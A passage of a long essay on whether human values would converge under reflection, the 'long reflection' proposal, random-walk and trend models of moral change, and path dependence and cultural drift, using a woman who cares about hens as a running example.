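Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* has the same limit, since the AI acts on extrapolated wishes only as far as most people would share them. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values may not converge as one of the proposal's main problems. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered his 2004 text obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and thought it had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

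### How the order of reflection can matter

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to subjectivism, doubts that even one person has a single set of idealised values to extrapolate. The result may depend on how they reflect and in what order.

Suppose the woman reads two books. In one, a biologist describes how most wild animals starve or get eaten soon after birth. In the other, a naturalist argues that wild creatures have lives of their own, which people have no business managing. If she reads the biologist first, she comes to care mainly about how much animals suffer, and later finds the naturalist eloquent but callous. If she reads the naturalist first, she comes to think that cages are wrong because they take over an animal's life, and the biologist's figures strike her as sad facts that don't call for a response. She has the same information and makes no logical error in either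 case, but whether she would end predation depends on which book she read first.

Even if she reread both books with an open mind, she might just confirm what she already thinks, because her first choice has already changed her.

Deciding which version holds her true idealised values requires a procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing one. Giving her full information isn't enough, because two fully informed versions of her could still weigh things differently. It could also turn her into a mind so vast that her present self couldn't understand what it cared about. She could use the procedure she favours now, but she may be torn between several or favour a mistaken one. Using the procedure her idealised self would favour is circular, and far too many procedures would produce a self who favours them, including brainwashing so thorough that she would remember it as the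 moment she discovered the truth.

Carlsmith still sees a use for idealised versions of a person. They may agree on much of what to avoid, since hardly any plausible version will want to spend their life eating bricks. He suggests treating them as advisers and accepting that, at some point, people have to decide what to value because there is nothing further to discover.

#### Simulated reflection

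Some philosophers have used computer models to study how often reflection from different starting points leads to the same place. They simulate reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, in which people adjust their particular judgements and their general principles until the two fit together.

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) illustrates the method with three judgements. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that it is wrong to kill one person to save five explains the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. A thinker could give up the second judgement or look for another principle, and these choices might lead to different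 views.

The simulated thinkers score each combination of commitments and theory as follows:

*Z* = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments, systematicity is higher for simple theories that imply a lot, and faithfulness measures how close the commitments stay to the original ones. With these weights, a thinker in the trolley case keeps the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong.

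Freivogel ran a simulation from 26,000 starting points, in pairs that shared the same seven sentences and the same randomly generated arguments linking them. About half reached a full equilibrium. Of these, 77% could reach only one, so a single thinker's end point was usually predictable. The rest could reach more than one because the program broke ties at random. In 2,444 pairs, each thinker had exactly one possible equilibrium, but only 648 of those pairs (27%) reached the same one.

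Reflection did bring the thinkers closer together, though. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% to 31%. Freivogel thinks this was largely because all the thinkers favoured simple, wide-ranging theories. People who don't share that preference have less reason to expect reflection to lead them to the same values.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter also found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though their model guaranteed that each member reached one. Neither result translates directly to real people. Freivogel's thinkers never talk to each other, and talking might have helped them agree. But real moral views contain far more than seven sentences, which leaves more room for ties, and Freivogel has little hope that reflection outside the model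 would be more likely to produce a single answer.

### The case against expecting convergence

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to bring it about. They call this particularly demanding kind of agreement "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". By motivation they mean wanting to do whatever is best, and changing course on learning that something else is better. Someone who campaigns for hens, and would carry on even if she learned that another cause mattered more, doesn't have this motivation. They also assume reasonably good conditions, in which no early lock-in has already ruled out the best futures.

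They set the bar so high because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If they are right, broad agreement isn't enough, because one wrong answer, for instance about which beings matter, could lose most of that value.

People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't find this very encouraging, because health is useful whatever one's aims. People who think only pleasure matters and people who want to satisfy preferences can both support hospitals today, but with far better technology the first group might aim for a kind of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left.

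Pressure to conform also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People also haven't reflected much yet, so values that are close together now may be very far apart after much more reflection.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think past moral progress is also weak evidence that reflection would make different values converge, partly because people judge that progress by values they got from the same history. They also argue that much of it came from groups campaigning for themselves, which animals such as chickens can't do.

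Their main argument applies whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct moral view will probably strike most people as weird or even alien, so they may not act on it even if they learn it. If it is false, nothing pulls people towards the same values, and they face too many open choices to agree by luck. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. Shared human preferences are much too vague to settle that. People can also choose different ways of reflecting, for example by giving more weight to intuition or to simplicity.

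The anti-realist half of this argument seems stronger. If people can discover moral facts at all, their considered judgements are presumably some guide to those facts, so the truth shouldn't be completely alien to them. It could still be unwelcome, for example if people had a duty to give away most of their income.

Very capable AI advisers might help with some of this by correcting factual mistakes and errors of reasoning. But people may pick advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. They may also choose not to act on the values they expect reflection would give them. For example, someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that after endless reflection they would spend the money on something else, and buy the present anyway.

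Greater wealth might also make people more generous, because they would run out of things they wanted for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this, but they estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return, and some selfish desires, such as owning ever more galaxies, have no natural limit.

### How much people already agree

Sauer is more hopeful. He argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement, because cultures tend to pass on practices that serve people's legitimate interests and to preserve them in institutions. Scientists discredit prejudices, excluded groups demand rights, and people who experiment with new ways of living show that the old rules weren't necessary. As societies grow, they also have reason to cooperate with more people on fairer terms. Sauer doesn't believe in objective moral facts, and his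 argument doesn't require them.

He also doesn't expect all societies to reach one final morality. He supports trusting a process without knowing where it will lead by comparing values to a car's headlights, which light up only a short stretch of road but are good enough for the whole trip.

Sauer calls moral convergence a "myth" because he thinks people never disagreed much about fundamentals. He points to basic evaluative dispositions, strategies for cooperating and values that appear across cultures, though he accepts that people disagree plenty about less basic matters. He also thinks this agreement is awkward for moral realists. In physics, where there are objective facts, only a few experts understand the best theories. If morality were similar, ethicists should have discovered important truths that nobody else knew, but he sees few if any.

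MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept much of this evidence. If nearly everyone agrees that cruelty is wrong and cooperation is good, people can live together and correct many abuses, but they still have to decide whether to end predation and how many people there should be. Sauer's kind of progress might be enough if many different decent societies would be almost as good as the best one, but it isn't enough if missing one truth can forfeit most of the future's value.

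Sauer's mechanisms also seem to work best for beings who can cooperate or protest. He suggests that families will speak up for young children and severely disabled people who can't do so themselves, but gazelles have no human relatives to speak up for them.

### Bargaining between moral views

People who never agree may still make a deal, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is more promising than relying on agreement. Deals could work even if only a small minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, came to hold the correct view and wanted to act on it.

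In their simplest example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people with ordinary moral views might take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to utilitarians, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The woman and her granddaughter could perhaps agree to leave Earth's wild places alone and never introduce predators to another planet.

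Trade works best between people who want different kinds of things. Two groups who care about worship but follow different gods have little to offer each other, though either could trade well with an environmentalist. Trade works badly if each side wants as many resources as possible for its own specific purpose. A minority also needs some power to bargain with, and a majority could ban what the minority values most.

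MacAskill and Moorhouse are especially worried about threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the gains from trade.

MacAskill wrote in 2022 that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5–10%.

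### The long reflection

A bargain depends on what people want when they make it, which is a reason to think carefully before making one that can't be undone. Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction and comparable disasters to a very low level, then enter a "long reflection" to work out what is of value, and only afterwards take irreversible steps such as settling other stars.

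*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical post on the EA Forum, quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. In *What We Owe the Future*, he adds that societies should stay diverse and that people should be fairly free to move between them, since where they move is some evidence of which societies are better. Ord wants people to be sufficiently confident of the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each bold step, but he doesn't require agreement on every detail.

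Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change comes from many small choices as well as a few dramatic decisions. The small choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing these for centuries would take much more control than preventing a nuclear war. Hanson thinks it would amount to world government, whereas Ord hopes the bare minimum of binding international rules will be enough.

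Hanson also expects that people who grew up in a static world of discussion would come to think of it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly asks why people who had philosophised together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. The danger is greater if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about convergence, because a society that kept waiting for a consensus that never came would be locked into the pause.

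The EA Forum post raises a different concern, that a pause in growth and competition would make people worse at thinking. Commerce, engineering and war all punish those who misunderstand the world. Without growth, people would fight over shares of a fixed total and use moral arguments as weapons. The post concedes that MacAskill may not intend to stop economic growth. Competition may also do little to improve ethical thinking in particular, since war rewards ideas that help win wars, whether or not they are good.

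In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, another EA Forum discussion, several people defend the proposal. One argues that the alternatives are worse, because AI might destroy humanity or economic competition might erode what people value. Another points out that most of human history was fairly static, so people may cope with stasis better than Hanson expects. A further argument, which draws on Bostrom, is that if the future could be vast, even a small reduction in the risk of ruining it is worth waiting thousands of years for.

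A further reply is that a long reflection could forbid only irreversible changes and allow those that are very hard to reverse. Another participant answers that this rule might forbid very little, because with enough money and coordination people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Someone else worries that a reflection that begins only after the major risks have passed would come too late to help, since on most forecasts people will have settled what happens with AGI within a century or two.

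Hanson allows that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider especially important decisions. During that time, people could debate predation and perhaps try ending it on one small island, but they couldn't yet wipe out the last wild predators. Someone would still have to decide when to end the debate.

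## What approval of past moral change shows about future change

A society that never holds a long reflection will keep changing its values without a plan, and the woman who cares about hens may be content with that. She approves of how values have changed so far, since people have turned against slavery, given women the vote and begun to let hens out of cages. Yudkowsky adds that burning a cat alive was once popular entertainment. Given this record, she expects values to keep improving by her standards.

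Many people have reasoned like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress* links the belief that history tends towards freedom to the Enlightenment and contrasts it with the view that history is a sequence of random events. But random events could have left the woman with the same impression.

### How a random path appears to lead to the present

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Is Morality Preference?*, the character Obert offers free speech, democracy and the end of slavery as evidence of moral progress. Subhan, who thinks morality is a kind of preference, answers that even someone wandering at random will see continuous "advancement" towards the present if they compare each earlier position with their current one. In a follow-up post, Yudkowsky imagines a chart of how much past values differ from today's. The line falls to zero at the present, so extending it would mean predicting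 that future values will differ from today's by less than today's differ from themselves, which is impossible.

Suppose a society has *n* values. At each step, every value moves up or down by a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of *s*², so that *s* is the typical size of a move. The moves are independent of each other. Now compare today's society with the same society *k* steps earlier or later. On any one value, the difference is the sum of *k* random moves. Squaring that sum gives *k* squared moves, which average *s*² each, and products of different moves, which average zero. Adding up all the values gives:

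expected squared distance from today = *n* × *s*² × *k*

With 100 values and *s* = 0.1, *n* × *s*² is 1, so the typical distance is the square root of the number of steps.

| Steps from today | −100 | −50 | −25 | 0 | +25 | +50 | +100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from today's values | 10 | 7.1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7.1 | 10 |

Values in this society change in no particular direction, but its historians would find that their ancestors had steadily moved toward modern views. Progress would seem to speed up, since the distance from today's values takes 75 steps to fall from 10 to 5 and only 25 more to reach zero. After today the distance grows again, reaching 5 after 25 steps and 10 after 100.

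The illusion is more reliable when a society has many values. A single value that drifts at random has about a 35% chance of having been closer to today's level 100 steps ago than 50 steps ago, so its history might well look like decline. With a hundred such values, these chance reversals mostly cancel out, and almost every such society would seem to have been moving toward its present values.

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines values that can only range from −1 to +1. Their distance from today's values would eventually level off (at about 8 for a hundred values), but it would still fall to zero at the present and then rise.

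People at any other date would see the same thing. One commenter on *Future-Proof Ethics*, Karnofsky's essay about making choices that will still look good after much moral progress, suggests that a conservative Christian from hundreds of years ago might find today's society very sinful. The commenter thinks followers of Confucianism, Jainism or Buddhism might also see severe decline, even if they gave up their supernatural beliefs.

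A randomly changing society or a steadily improving one could have produced the history the woman sees, so that history shouldn't make her much more confident of either. This doesn't show that values do change at random. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the same point to Karnofsky with a graph of simulated random walks, said he doesn't believe they do.

She might reply that she doesn't treat the present as the standard, because many hens are still in cages. Yudkowsky considers a similar reply. He isn't sure of the moral status of chimpanzees, and can easily imagine a future civilisation that counts them as people and condemns ours for how it treated them. He concedes that this doesn't prove there has been progress. The woman's ideals are a little ahead of her society's, but they grew out of the same history, so even if past moral change had been random, it would still seem to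 have moved toward them.

She could instead choose a fixed standard, such as less suffering on farms, and check the record against it. This is a better test because the record could have failed it, since farm suffering could have gone up. She would still need to explain why people started to care about that standard. Yudkowsky raises this problem for anyone who equates progress with democracy, because people who did not hold democracy as an ideal must at some point have come to hold it. If that happened by accident, people could lose the ideal the same way.

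### When the trend is real

Suppose, then, that concern for animals does rise steadily, starting at 0 on some scale and gaining one unit a decade. The woman's ideal is 3, where hens are out of cages and lions still hunt.

| Decade | Society's position | Distance from her ideal | Her view of the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Approves |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Approves |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Approves |
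| 4 | 4 | 1 | Objects |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Objects |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | Objects |

After thirty years, she has approved of every change she has seen. She would be right to predict that the trend will continue, but wrong to expect that she will keep approving of it. From the next decade onwards, the same trend moves society away from her ideal, and by the sixth decade society is as far from it as it was at the start.

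Her granddaughter, whose ideal is 6, approved of the same three changes, so the two women's records of approval were identical until the fourth decade. In the same way, people who have campaigned together for years may want quite different futures.

Measuring how far past values were from today's wouldn't warn her either. If the hundred values in the earlier example also get a constant push, which moves the whole set by a distance *m* at each step, the formula becomes:

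expected squared distance from today = *n* × *s*² × *k* + *m*² × *k*²

This is also the same for the past and the future. With *m* = 0.1, the push contributes almost nothing over four steps, as much as chance over 100 steps, and ten times as much as chance over 1,000 steps. Even with a strong trend, the past would seem to approach the present and the future would seem to move away from it.

She would have more reason to be confident if she knew that whatever drives the trend weakens near 3. It might weaken if most supporters lose interest once the cages are gone, but it might not if campaign groups with staff and donors look for another cause.

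### Selection for what sounds good

In the overshoot example, the trend leads somewhere other than where the woman wants to end up. Kokotajlo describes how a process that used to produce good changes could start to produce bad ones. His argument relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of something good tends to become a worse guide to it once people try hard to improve the measure.

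He supposes that moral ideas spread because they sound good and feel good to believe, help people solve practical problems such as growing crops or surviving the winter, make the people they affect happier, or lead believers to have more children. He suggests that the last three mattered a great deal in small farming villages. As societies became richer, people gained more status by saying things that sound good and less by passing on their genes. He thinks this might be why acceptance of homosexuality grew. That change was good, but the same process might later favour harmful ideas that sound good.

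Something similar could happen with hens. "Let hens live naturally" sounds kind, and while most hens live in cages, following it leads to the right changes. Once all hens are in well-run barns, the same slogan might lead people to support turning them out among foxes. The woman's ideal needn't have changed for the slogan to stop being a good guide to it.

Kokotajlo says he made up his model on the spot and that it is probably wrong in many ways, and he gives no actual example of a harmful later change. His argument therefore shows only that such a change is possible. How worrying that is depends on what makes moral ideas spread.

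In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) propose that an opinion gains ground when people can defend it with arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. These arguments appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority or purity appeal mainly to conservatives. The researchers asked people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of 33 moral issues. The more the arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favoured one side, the faster that side tended to gain support around the world (a correlation of 0.63).

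This is somewhat reassuring, because harm and fairness are at least reasons for holding a moral view. But participants rated only whether an argument applied to a position, and nobody checked whether the argument was correct, so the result also fits a process in which the positions easiest to defend in conversation gain support. None of the 33 issues concerned animals. The theory's prediction was also badly wrong for equal rights for legal immigrants, which lost support although the arguments favoured them.

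### Endorsing changes one at a time

Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, replies that he never meant to trust whatever the future brings. By moral progress he means only changes that the reader considers progress, whether because they get closer to an objective truth or because they come from better knowledge and reasoning. He calls himself a "quasi-realist", meaning that he doesn't think morality is objective but cares what he would think after learning and reflecting more. He says that a reader who regards the growing acceptance of homosexuality as a random change disagrees with him deeply.

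This answers the charge of circularity well. The woman can call the cage ban progress because hens suffer less under it, without mentioning when it happened or what most people now believe. But she can no longer use the word to forecast. If progress means the changes she endorses, she will endorse any future progress by definition, but she still won't know how much of it to expect.

In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo said he suspected that he and Karnofsky mostly agreed. He would put a lot of trust in a future society's conclusions if it had reached them by a reliable process. But he couldn't specify which processes are reliable, and he didn't know which of them had produced the good changes of the past.

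The researcher Stuart Armstrong expects progress in some kinds of values and drift in others. He thinks most clear cases of progress consist of treating people better whom society used to treat badly. Armstrong thinks almost everyone in history would have agreed that a slave should go free if the slave would benefit and society would lose nothing. In his view, those who defended slavery mostly relied on false beliefs about who benefited or on the supposed losses to others. He expects changes of this sort to continue as people learn more about how to help each other and have the means to do it.

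Other values seem to have no such direction. People in the past might be horrified at how rarely we see our second cousins, or at how meekly we let courts defend our honour. Societies also strike different balances between pride and humility, or honesty and tact, and Armstrong sees no reason to think these balances are improving. Our descendants will probably come to differ from us on these matters, as we differ from our ancestors.

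His critics doubt that the line is so clear. One objects that somebody always loses out when a slave is freed, because the owner no longer has the slave's labor. Another points out that some white Southerners before the American Civil War seem to have valued racial hierarchy for its own sake, as other people value family life. If so, learning the facts wouldn't have changed their minds.

Armstrong's division is still useful, but it doesn't help the woman much. Releasing hens from cages is a change with a direction, since it benefits creatures that people used to treat badly. Saving gazelles from lions seems to be one too, at least from the gazelles' point of view. The changes that look most like progress may therefore be the ones that take society past her ideal.

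### Testing for a direction

Schwitzgebel suggests settling the matter with data from many cultures over centuries or millennia. On the Arc of History Theory, each value has a correct level, and cultures slowly tend towards it. If the correct level is +0.8, a culture at −0.6 might move to −0.4, −0.1, back to −0.2 and then to +0.2. Cultures already near +0.8 would stay close or soon return. On the Random Walk Theory, no level is hard to leave, and trends in some cultures run opposite to those in others. He would look for "magnetic" values and for trends that run one way.

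It helps to separate four kinds of change:

| Kind of change | What determines the next move | What many cultures' records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Chance alone | Trends in both directions, and no level that cultures return to |
| Steady trend | Chance plus a constant push | The same direction everywhere, with no stopping point |
| Magnetic value | Chance plus a pull towards one level | Cultures approach the level from both sides and stay near it |
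| Momentum | Chance plus part of the previous move | Long runs one way within a culture, but different directions in different cultures |

Magnetism, the pull of a value toward a particular level, matters more to the woman than direction does, because a steady trend would overshoot her ideal. If a value typically moves by 0.1 at each step and the pull closes a tenth of its distance from the magnetic level, the value will usually stay within about 0.23 of that level. Without the pull, it would typically be one unit from where it started after 100 steps.

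Finding a magnetic value wouldn't show that it was a good one. Schwitzgebel credits François Kammerer with the example of "Capitalist Dominance", a theory that predicts a long-term trend in values, but not toward a moral goal. A reader suggests that groups that cooperate on a larger scale outcompete smaller ones, so loyalties widen from clans to nations and perhaps to humanity. That might look like growing justice, but it gives no reason to expect moral concern to extend to animals such as gazelles.

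Another reader points out that if a random walk has momentum, meaning it tends to keep moving in the same direction, early accidents can set off a long run that looks just like a trend. Schwitzgebel agrees, and says this is why he would rather compare cultures than rely on the history of one. He also thinks researchers could account for momentum if they knew how long it usually lasted.

Biologists already have a formula for this kind of motion. In *3D collagen architecture induces a conserved migratory and transcriptional response*, a study of moving cells, the researchers fit their data to a walk with speed *S* and persistence time *P*, which is roughly how long a cell remembers its direction. Leaving out measurement error, the expected squared distance after a time *t* is:

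2*S*²*P* × (*t* − *P*(1 − e^(−*t*/*P*)))

Suppose a value moves at one unit a decade and its momentum lasts about a century (both figures are invented). Over forty years it would typically travel about 3.8 units, while a steady trend at that speed would cover 4, a difference too small to detect in real data. Over a thousand years the distances would be 42 and 100 units, which are much easier to tell apart.

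#### What the existing data can do

The best opinion surveys cover only about forty years, but they are evidence against the simplest random walk. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) used data up to 2010 to predict American opinion on 63 issues in 2018. A forecast of no change had a typical error of 6.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a forecast that extended past trends. When they later forecast opinion in 2021, past trends gave the right direction for 60% of issues, only somewhat better than a coin toss. Momentum would explain these results as well as a steady trend would.

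The 2025 study comes closer to Schwitzgebel's comparison between cultures. Strimling and colleagues randomly split 94 societies into two halves 300 times, and the pattern of change in one half always resembled the pattern in the other, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. If each society had its own independent momentum, the societies should have changed in different directions. But they trade, watch each other's films and copy each other's laws, so their changes may all be part of a single walk with shared momentum.

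Cultures that developed separately would make a better test, but they are hard to find even in the distant past. *Was There Ever an Axial Age?*, by Whitehouse, François and colleagues, examines the theory that several ancient civilisations independently developed more universal moral ideas between about 800 and 200 BCE. They conclude that many of these civilisations had influenced each other for a long time. Across 13 regions, they traced 12 principles, such as that the law applies to everyone and that rulers are not gods. Societies generally gained more of these principles than they lost, though some gave up principles they had held.

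The same researchers report that human sacrifice occurred in under 10% of small-scale societies, in over 80% of mid-scale ones and in few very large ones. Someone who watched a growing society pass through only one of these stages would have misjudged the direction of the whole history.

A study of 60 societies found that all of them approved of seven cooperative rules, such as helping one's family and returning favours. Those rules seem like good candidates for magnetic values, but they are too general to settle much about how hens should be treated.

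#### What a better test would need

Palaeontologists face the same problem with fossils. *Through Time and Across Traits* explains that they call a series directional if its average step differs from zero, and that they check whether a directional model fits better than a random walk or a model of no net change. A weak trend can look like noise from one step to the next and become visible only over long periods. *Approaches to Macroevolution* reports that sustained directional change is the least common pattern in the fossil record. Values may not change the way shells or teeth do, but this finding is a reason not to assume that long histories usually have a direction.

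A trend whose average step is a tenth the size of a typical random step takes about 400 steps to move twice as far as chance alone typically would. At one step per decade, that is 4,000 years of records from one culture, or a century of records from each of forty unrelated cultures. The measurements would also have to be good. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) shows that with few and noisy data points, the usual method can either overestimate or underestimate directional change.

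No surveys exist from the thirteenth century, so researchers have to infer its values from what people wrote. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) traced attitudes to slavery and democracy over centuries by looking at which other words appeared in similar contexts. For *ProgressGym* (2024), researchers trained a separate language model on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and tested the models' values. They found that values mostly changed gradually, though some returned and others shifted abruptly. Results on questions about basic moral concerns were very similar across the centuries.

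Methods like these could create a trend where none exists. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) reports that an accurate emotion classifier made steadily more mistakes as the language became more archaic. If a program misreads older texts more often, and its mistakes tend to be in the same direction, its results will show values moving in a consistent direction even if they haven't changed. *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (2026) recommends adapting models to the language of the period and checking their results against expert judgement or independent historical evidence.

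Better software can't recover the views of people who left no writing. *Chronologic* (2026) describes the written record as a biased sample of past behaviour, and the bias changes over time. As more people learn to read and write, farm workers and servants begin to appear in the sources alongside priests and landowners. A society's recorded values could then shift considerably without anyone changing their mind.

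## Models of path dependence and cultural drift

Researchers can also study changing values without historical records by assuming a simple rule for how values spread and working out what kind of history it would produce. In a random walk, every step counts equally towards where the walk ends up. Under some other rules, the first few steps count far more than later ones, so a few early accidents could determine a society's lasting values.

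### How early accidents can settle an outcome

The standard example is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The chance of drawing two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are just as likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible count of reds is equally likely. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

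Before the first draw, the final share has a variance of 1/12. After *n* draws, the best forecast of the final share is the current share. Across many urns, that current share has a variance of *n*/(12(*n* + 2)), and subtracting it gives the uncertainty that remains:

average remaining variance = 1/12 − *n*/(12(*n* + 2)) = 1/(6(*n* + 2))

| Draws so far | Average remaining variance | Part of the original variance |
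|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 100% |
| 1 | 1/18 | 67% |
| 10 | 1/72 | 17% |
| 100 | 1/612 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1/6,012 | 0.2% |

The first ten draws remove five sixths of the variance in the final colour shares, while draws 101 to 1,000 remove less than 2%. If eight of the first ten balls drawn are red, red's expected final share is 75%, and it has only about a 3% chance of ending up in the minority, even though red had no inherent advantage.

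The economist W. Brian Arthur used processes like this to study increasing returns, which arise when a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), two kinds of buyer, each with a different favourite technology, arrive in random order. A chance run of one kind can give its favourite such a lead that even the other kind starts buying it. One technology then takes the whole market, whereas Pólya's urn nearly always keeps a mixture of colours. The winning technology may not be the one that would have served people best.

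### Where values behave like the urn

Some of the same feedback affects values. Children learn from the adults around them, so a common value has more people to teach it. A church or university that promotes people with orthodox views also gives them a say in whom to promote next.

Conformity can have an even stronger effect. In the model from *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (2018), people choose between two norms, and a weight *m* sets how much they care about doing what others do rather than what benefits them. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented figures, that the old norm is worth 1 to each person, the new norm is worth 2, and being in the majority is also worth 1. While everyone follows the old norm, each person scores (1 − *m*) × 1 + *m* × 1 = 1. Someone who switches alone scores 2 × (1 − *m*). If *m* is above one half, nobody switches, even though everyone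 would score 2 − *m*, which is more than 1, if they all switched together.

The same paper draws on research suggesting that societies under serious threat need strong norms, while safer ones can tolerate more deviance. If so, values that survive a period of threat may weaken once conditions improve.

The urn is also a poor model of values because it keeps every ball forever, so each new ball changes the proportions less than the last. People die and are replaced, and in a town of a hundred each newcomer is 1% of the population, however old the town is. An early majority is therefore less secure than it would be in the urn. If each newcomer copies someone at random, the share of people holding each value keeps changing until everyone holds the same one, and even then someone can reintroduce a value that was lost.

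The colours in an urn are also interchangeable. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021) deliberately ignores the differences between types to compare how popularity affects copying in different areas of culture. This simplification is reasonable for first names, but it leaves out a lot when the types are moral views, because people can ask, for example, whether cages hurt hens and change their minds about the answer.

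Whether cultures stay distinct also depends on who can copy whom. *Homophily, Cultural Drift and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups* simulates people who influence others similar to them and whose traits occasionally change at random. When everyone's contacts are fixed, these random changes push the whole population towards a single culture. When people can also change their contacts, they form groups with no ties between them. Each group's culture may still change, but the groups remain distinct.

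### The QWERTY dispute

An outcome fixed by early accidents may not be a bad one, and people may still be able to leave it. Economists have argued about this for decades, mostly using the example of typewriter keyboards. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David described how the QWERTY layout began partly as a way to stop a nineteenth-century typewriter from jamming. Typists learned the layout that employers had, and employers bought the machines that typists knew, so the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days.

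Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. Dvorak, who stood to gain, seems to have been involved in the Navy's tests, and a more careful government study in 1956 found that retraining wasn't worthwhile. They also argued that if another layout were much better, somebody could have made money by helping firms switch.

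*Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) distinguishes outcomes that depend on early events but do no harm, outcomes that people regret but couldn't have foreseen, and outcomes that people could have improved for a net gain. It expresses doubt that markets produce many of the last kind. David maintained that path dependence describes how a process works, whether or not the result is bad.

Both sides of the keyboard dispute could agree to measure typing speed and the cost of retraining, but people who disagree about cages have no such common measure. A slow typist would also be glad of a faster keyboard, whereas people who grow up with a norm may not want to escape it. The dispute still gives us a reason not to treat a lasting norm as a mistake merely because it began by accident.

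### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Urn models include no selection against harmful norms. Hanson thinks that societies with such norms used to tend to die out, but that this has largely stopped. *My Culture Posts*, his index of writing on the subject, lists dozens of posts, starting with an essay from April 2024.

On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson defines "cultural drift" as any cultural change that comes neither from selection nor from an evolved way of responding to circumstances. People may like such a change, but they have no particular reason to think it will help their culture survive. This differs from value drift, which is change that the earlier holders of the values would reject. *A Computational Model for Measuring Adaptability Among U.S. Farmers* (2026) uses "drift" in a narrower sense than Hanson's, borrowed from genetics, to mean the part that chance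 plays in cultural change.

The theory starts from the difference between things people can vary alone and things they have to do together. A firm can try new software without asking anyone, but a couple can't easily ignore their society's norms about marriage or schooling, and paid organ donation is legal only in Iran. Such shared norms vary mainly between cultures, so selection has to work mainly by whole cultures growing or dying. *Cultural commons and cultural evolution* (2010) supports part of this, explaining that conformity can keep people within a group similar and groups different from each other, which makes selection between groups more plausible.

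Hanson argues that competition between cultures matters a great deal. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says that more of today's species descend from life in fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs and rivers, than from life in large open ones. He also says that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones, even though new ideas spread more easily inside a big firm. These are loose analogies, but they make it less surprising that competition between cultures could matter more than improvement within them.

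Hanson thinks selection can keep shared norms working only if there are enough cultures, and failing ones lose out quickly, compared with how fast cultures and their surroundings change. He thinks all these conditions have worsened.

| Condition | Around 1700, on Hanson's account | Now, on Hanson's account |
|---|---|---|
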